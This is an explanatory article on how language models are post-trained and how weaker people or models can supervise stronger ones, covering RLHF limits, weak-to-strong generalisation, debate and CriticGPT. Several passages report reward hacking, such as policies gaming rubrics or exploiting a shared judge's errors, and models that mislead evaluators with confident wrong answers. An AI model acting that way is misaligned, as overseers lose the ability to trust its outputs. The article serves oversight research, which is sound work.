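Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a question and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

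During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It wrote about 5.3 million answers, and no person had to judge them. People had still supplied the questions, reference answers and tests, and the base model had learned from a vast amount of human writing.

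The check covered only the answer and the format, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly less accurate but its reasoning easier to follow.

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a wrong program can pass a few simple tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. There is no test for other qualities, such as whether an apology sounds sincere.

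DeepSeek-R1 needed preferences for general use, but DeepSeek got most of these from a model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. To limit length bias, DeepSeek matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset. It trained one reward model on these pairs and a second on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked over-optimisation.

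### Rubrics and published rules

A rubric is a middle option between a checkable answer and a general preference. It lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should do. A model judges which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share of the points the answer earns.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. A doctor might give 3 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 2 for asking which tablets they take, 2 for suggesting they speak to a pharmacist, and 1 for keeping the answer short. An answer that does everything except mention the pharmacist earns 6 of the 8 points, for a reward of 0.75.

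Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without verifiable answers. With a rubric, the judge answers narrower questions than "which answer is better?", so it has less room to reward a confident tone. But the policy can still learn to mention every item without answering well, and it loses no points for errors that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

A rubric covers one prompt or one type of prompt, whereas the principles in Constitutional AI applied to every harmful request. Some companies now publish much broader documents on how their models should behave, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (since 2023) and OpenAI's Model Spec (since 2024). Both companies have revised these documents. The 16 principles from 2022 were an early research version that Anthropic's researchers chose fairly unsystematically.

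Bai and colleagues argued that a short list of principles is easier to examine than tens of thousands of private comparisons, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Outsiders can check a model's behaviour against its developer's stated intentions if the rules are published, but they can't tell from the rules how many human judgements went into training or how well the training worked.

### The recipes of 2025 and 2026

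Open developers now combine these methods in long sequences. Lambert and Timbers (2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*) think recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the previous three years.

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in December 2025. Its training closely follows that of Tülu 3, starting with demonstrations, then using comparisons for DPO, and ending with verifiable rewards based on automatic checks. DPO works the same way whether people or models made the comparisons, so you can't tell from the order of the stages which the comparisons came from.

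DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra use a newer method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics, code and the use of software tools, each through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A general student model then generates its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of the relevant specialist.

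If the student gave a token 40%, training makes that token more likely when the specialist would have given it 80%, and less likely when the specialist would have given it 10%. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas an automatic check usually gives one reward for a whole answer. According to Lambert and Timbers, the method spread partly because training on mathematics, code and tool use in one run eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others.

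In this design, the student's immediate feedback comes from other models. Automatic checks can train the specialists in mathematics and code. Human comparisons or AI feedback can shape specialists in areas without such checks, and the student then learns those preferences indirectly. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten specialists, and NVIDIA ran the distillation twice for Nemotron. Other models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, were still trained with more conventional stages of reinforcement learning.

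Models must also have written most of the demonstrations, because there was far too much text for annotators to write. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the first stage of supervised fine-tuning used 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens each. That is as many as 60 billion tokens, about 80,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a smaller model from the same family, shows more clearly where human preferences fit into training. It describes three stages of reinforcement learning. The main one uses verifiable rewards across many tasks, the next concentrates on software engineering, and the last is RLHF, to improve instruction-following and general conversational quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also puts RLHF last.

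The name "RLHF" no longer shows how much people contributed to training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), for example, used a reward model derived from Nemotron 3 Ultra for its RLHF stage. A developer that reuses an existing reward model can run an RLHF stage without collecting new human comparisons.

Companies with closed models disclose much less. When Lambert and colleagues checked the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena in November 2024, no developer had released the data used for training after the base model. OpenAI named several kinds of reward in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but not the amount of human data behind each. We therefore can't tell whether the leading laboratories collect fewer human judgements than they did in 2022. The published recipes show only that a growing share of the feedback comes from sources other than people.

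### The work that people still do

Someone has to choose the tasks a model trains on. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an NVIDIA model on five sets of expert-built tasks, covering work such as software engineering and reading business documents. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points on 12 benchmarks. Mehta and Chen's company, Surge AI, sells such data and made four of the benchmarks. They compared the trained models with the original one, so the results show that the tasks were useful, but not whether models could have written equally good ones.

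Models already do part of the annotation. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Ultra to write olympiad proofs, which a program can't grade by comparing final answers. A DeepSeek model graded four attempts at each problem, and the team kept the 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one, two or three of those attempts. GPT-5.5 then graded the trained model's proofs in the evaluation.

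People also write the principles and rubrics. Each of the 16 principles in Constitutional AI applied to about 11,000 comparisons on average, so a badly worded principle could do far more damage than a careless annotator. Bai and colleagues thought a wider group should revise the principles before anyone used them outside research.

Difficult cases are a sensible place to spend the remaining annotation budget. If a model judge's preference changes when the order of the answers is swapped, or if two judges disagree, a person can review that pair. This won't catch mistakes that the judges share, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

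The strongest case for keeping human annotators is in evaluation. Lee and colleagues trained on AI labels but had three people rate each answer before claiming that the method worked, and Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to test their assistants. If the same model supplies the training labels and judges the result, its systematic errors affect both, and the trained model can score well by exploiting them.

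## What happens when annotators are weaker than the model?

RLHF and DPO both depend on people who can tell a better answer from a worse one. Annotators don't have to be right every time, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. If each annotator picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among 101 annotators will be right about 98% of the time.

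Suppose the worse answer reads more smoothly and contains an error that few people can spot, so each annotator picks the better answer only 40% of the time. With about 100 annotators, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more annotators brings that figure closer to zero. More labels reduce random error but not systematic error.

As models get better at a subject, fewer people can spot their errors in it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems set by leading experts. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before those experts solved them, and OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that the company says each resolve, or make substantial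 progress on, a long-standing open problem. Most professional annotators could judge such proofs only by how convincing they look.

### Which problems can better RLHF solve?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls a problem with RLHF tractable if developers could deal with it by improving RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

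Careless mistakes are tractable in this sense, and so is the risk of a dishonest annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Casper and colleagues also count missing information as tractable, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Casper et al., 2023) treats people's inability to judge performance on difficult tasks well as a fundamental problem. It cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors. The paper also considers it a fundamental problem that people can be misled, because training then rewards false confidence, as it did in later experiments by Wen and colleagues.

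Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary is not sharp. It also depends on what counts as RLHF. An annotator who uses an AI tool to check a proof still supplies a comparison, so a developer could call this either better RLHF or a different method.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, has defended RLHF as a starting point. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, gave his reasons for working on the method between 2017 and 2020 and said he still stood behind them. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the survey, quotes him as calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to "productively work on more challenging alignment problems", such as debate. Research on how people might supervise a stronger model needs a way to use human judgements in training, and RLHF provides one. Neither Christiano nor Casper's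 team treats ordinary RLHF as a complete solution, so they disagree less than the survey's title might suggest.

Other critics think research on RLHF did more harm than good. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one argued that the method was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, which had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. Both figures are rough guesses about the pace of AI development, not about how well RLHF works.

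### A small model in place of the annotator

It is hard to measure how well people supervise a model that outperforms them, because someone has to know the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and choosing tasks with known answers. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, followed three steps:

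1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score was the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

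performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its score is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

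A student model that learned only to copy its supervisor would do no better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. They thought this might happen because a large base model may already have most of what the task requires. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a piece of code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that ability.

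The outcome depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. If the supervisor always marks long answers as correct, the student can easily learn the same rule. Mistakes with no simple pattern are harder to copy.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

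The language tasks were questions with two possible answers, adapted from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. The share recovered rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students recovered close to none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap with the same supervisor. The researchers therefore tried bootstrapping, in which the weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels examples for a larger one, and so on. Using two intermediate models improved the chess results, especially for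 the largest students, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, had the poorest results. A small reward model, trained on human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT, labelled more comparisons to train a larger one. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the larger model to 62%.

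Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy against them, which could give worse results because of over-optimisation.

### Training the student to disagree

A student needs to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues encouraged this with a confidence loss, an extra training term that strengthens the student's own predictions. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the target for each example as

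target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

where α is usually 0.5. Suppose the weak supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With the confidence loss, the student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%. The student becomes less confident but still classifies the statement as true.

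With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. The loss reinforces a student's confident predictions whether they are right or wrong.

The confidence loss helped partly by reducing overfitting to the weak labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and recover nothing. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more than training to the end on language tasks, and about 5 more on reward modelling. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment.

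*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simplified problem that helps to explain this pattern. For example, a weak model might recognise a dog only by its face, and have to guess when a picture shows only the tail. Many pictures show both, and the weak model labels those correctly. A stronger model trained on its labels can learn from those pictures what a dog's tail looks like, and can then classify the tail-only pictures better than the weak model does.

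Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, such a student can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. In their experiments, training until the student fitted every label brought its error rate back up to roughly the supervisor's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), another theoretical study, also recommends against training for too long and says the supervisor needs to be well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

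### Is a small model a fair substitute for a person?

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is, partly because human mistakes may be much easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. If annotators believe a popular myth, that myth probably appears many times in the model's pretraining text, which offers far less opportunity to learn the peculiar errors of one small language model. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, but with human supervisors the trend could reverse, and a very capable model might simply learn to predict what an annotator would say.

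The answers, or something close to them, may also have appeared in the students' pretraining data. Web text contains many simple science questions with correct human answers, so the labels may only have had to bring out knowledge already there in the right form. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt were often about as effective as fine-tuning, which suggests this knowledge was easy to reach. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out.

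As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a stronger vision model. The stronger model had previously learned only from unlabelled images, yet when trained on AlexNet's labels it did significantly better than AlexNet. Pretraining on other people's answers therefore can't explain every case of weak-to-strong generalisation, though one experiment on pictures provides little evidence about knowledge beyond human reach.

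Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models. Adults would know the correct answers, so researchers could still calculate the performance gap recovered. They can't calculate it for a task that nobody can check, because they have no correct labels to train the ceiling model on.

### Unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of examples it had trained on, but people may have to supervise models on work that is difficult and unfamiliar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scanner and misreads images from another.

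In one experiment, a weak image classifier was trained on ordinary photographs and then used to label pictures from ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs degraded in 19 ways. A stronger model trained on those labels did worse than the weak classifier on 11 of the 19 types of degradation.

Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no information about which one that was. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on the best competing method by 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference training. In one of the preference tests, supervisors trained on helpfulness comparisons had to judge harmlessness. But weighting can't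 correct a mistake that all the supervisors share, and starting with the examples they agree on could reinforce it.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters labelled comparisons to train students with 8 billion. They then tested each student on new comparisons from the same dataset, and on other datasets that were also about helpfulness or harmlessness but came from different annotators.

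Success on one dataset often failed to carry over to another. One student, for example, beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on Anthropic's harmlessness data but by only 0.52 on a different harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces generally useful features of the base model with features specific to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from that of the original model. This resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that it applies to internal activity instead of output probabilities.

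ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one student trained with it on HelpSteer3-Preference beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on another helpfulness dataset but scored 2.61 points below the supervisor on Anthropic's.

The study also shows that the performance gap recovered is informative only when the ceiling is well above the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.0%, the student has recovered 1,000% of the gap by gaining one percentage point. Le and colleagues report values as extreme as 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, so they also measured plain differences in accuracy.

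### Using weak labels selectively

Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, questioned whether a student should learn from every weak label. They trained the student to estimate how likely it was to answer a question correctly. If the estimate was high, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the weak label, which the researchers adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

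The table shows the results when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and CosmosQA tests common-sense reasoning about a passage. The figures in brackets are the performance gap recovered.

| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, ordinary training | 77.9% (0.46) | 65.9% (0.04) | 72.0% (0.21) |
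| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% (0.61) | 62.2% (−0.11) | 73.4% (0.27) |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% (0.65) | 68.6% (0.15) | 75.1% (0.35) |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training did best on all three tasks, but on BoolQ the student recovered only 15% of the gap. The confidence loss, which had worked well in OpenAI's language experiments, left the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ. With a better supervisor, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen, selective training recovered 71%, 41% and 45% of the gap on the three tasks.

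The method still needs some correct labels. Lang and colleagues taught the student to estimate when its answers were reliable by comparing them with the known answers in other datasets. This ability carried over between the tasks they tried, but people could check the answers to all of those tasks. A model supervised on problems beyond human ability would have to judge its own reliability on a kind of problem for which no one had ever checked its answers.

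### Reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards

Supervision can also be weak when the reward comes from an answer key, because the key may be short or full of mistakes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on very few problems, with wrong reference answers, and with rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of correct answers.

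The results depended mostly on what the model had already learned. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text. When the researchers trained it on just eight problems, its reward rose for about 300 steps, and by then its score on a separate mathematics test had increased by 29.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, but it had largely memorised the training problems and had gained only 10.8 points on the same test.

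Wrong reference answers had a similar effect. Llama's results on mathematics got worse once at least half of the answers were wrong, though its training reward hardly changed. Qwen models coped with unreliable rewards in mathematics and science but not on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text. The researchers chose the error rates, so this isn't a direct test of learning from a less capable judge.

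The models that failed often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Rahman and colleagues corrected this in a small Llama base model by giving it more mathematical pretraining and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. The model then improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. These results fit the idea that weak supervision mostly brings out what a model already contains, and suggest that it will work least well on subjects that are new to the model.

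Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, studied what a strong model should learn from a weak one. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.3% on the 2024 AIME competition after reinforcement learning. When a 7-billion-parameter model that had scored 56.7% learned to imitate it, the larger model's score fell to roughly 50%.

The researchers then transferred only the changes that reinforcement learning had made to the small model. The reward for each token was

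log( small model's probability after reinforcement learning / its probability before )

DPO uses this ratio, the probability after training divided by the probability before, as an implicit reward. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a useful step from 20% to 40%, and the larger model already gives that step 60%. Imitating the small model would lower the larger model's probability towards 40%. The new method encourages the step instead, because the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. With this reward, the larger model's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a different model's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

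The small model had originally learned from automatic checks of its answers, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unreliable judges. But it shows that a weak model can help train another model even when it is a poor example to copy.

### Helping the annotator

All these methods are meant to get more from a weak supervisor's labels, whereas scalable oversight is meant to improve the labels, usually by giving annotators help from other models.

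In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses trained models to help annotators judge work they can't check alone. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write large programs, and annotators can't check a whole program themselves. They can still judge smaller things, such as whether a summary describes a function correctly or whether a test matches the specification. The developer uses RLHF to train assistants to write these summaries and tests, and annotators use the assistants when they compare whole programs. The resulting model can then help people judge something harder still.

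Each level relies on the one below, so an assistant's mistake can mislead annotators further up. In OpenAI's work on summarising books in parts, errors in the lower summaries similarly carried over into later ones.

Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a human judge decides which has won. Exposing flaws in the other's case helps a model win, so the judge may only need to settle one disputed step instead of checking the whole answer. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. If a false argument is more persuasive, the judge will reward it, as annotators already do with confident wrong answers.

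Debate and splitting up tasks needed much more capable models than their supporters expected. In his 2023 comments, Christiano said he had thought these methods would give interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by a factor of about 100. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the early work on RLHF, because researchers could have studied something else until larger models were available.

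OpenAI has since tried a simpler form of help, in which a model writes a critique and a person evaluates it. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. Annotators inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors to test for. The researchers then trained the critic with RLHF. On naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code.

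CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and a convincing false alarm can lead an annotator to mark down a correct program. Making its critiques more thorough caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

Inserted bugs are useful for testing because someone knows where they are, but they may be easier to find than the mistakes a stronger model would make. In another kind of test, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model using whatever help the researchers want to evaluate, and experts then check the results. Sandwiching works wherever a few people can still recognise the right answer, as the mathematicians who set the First Proof problems could.
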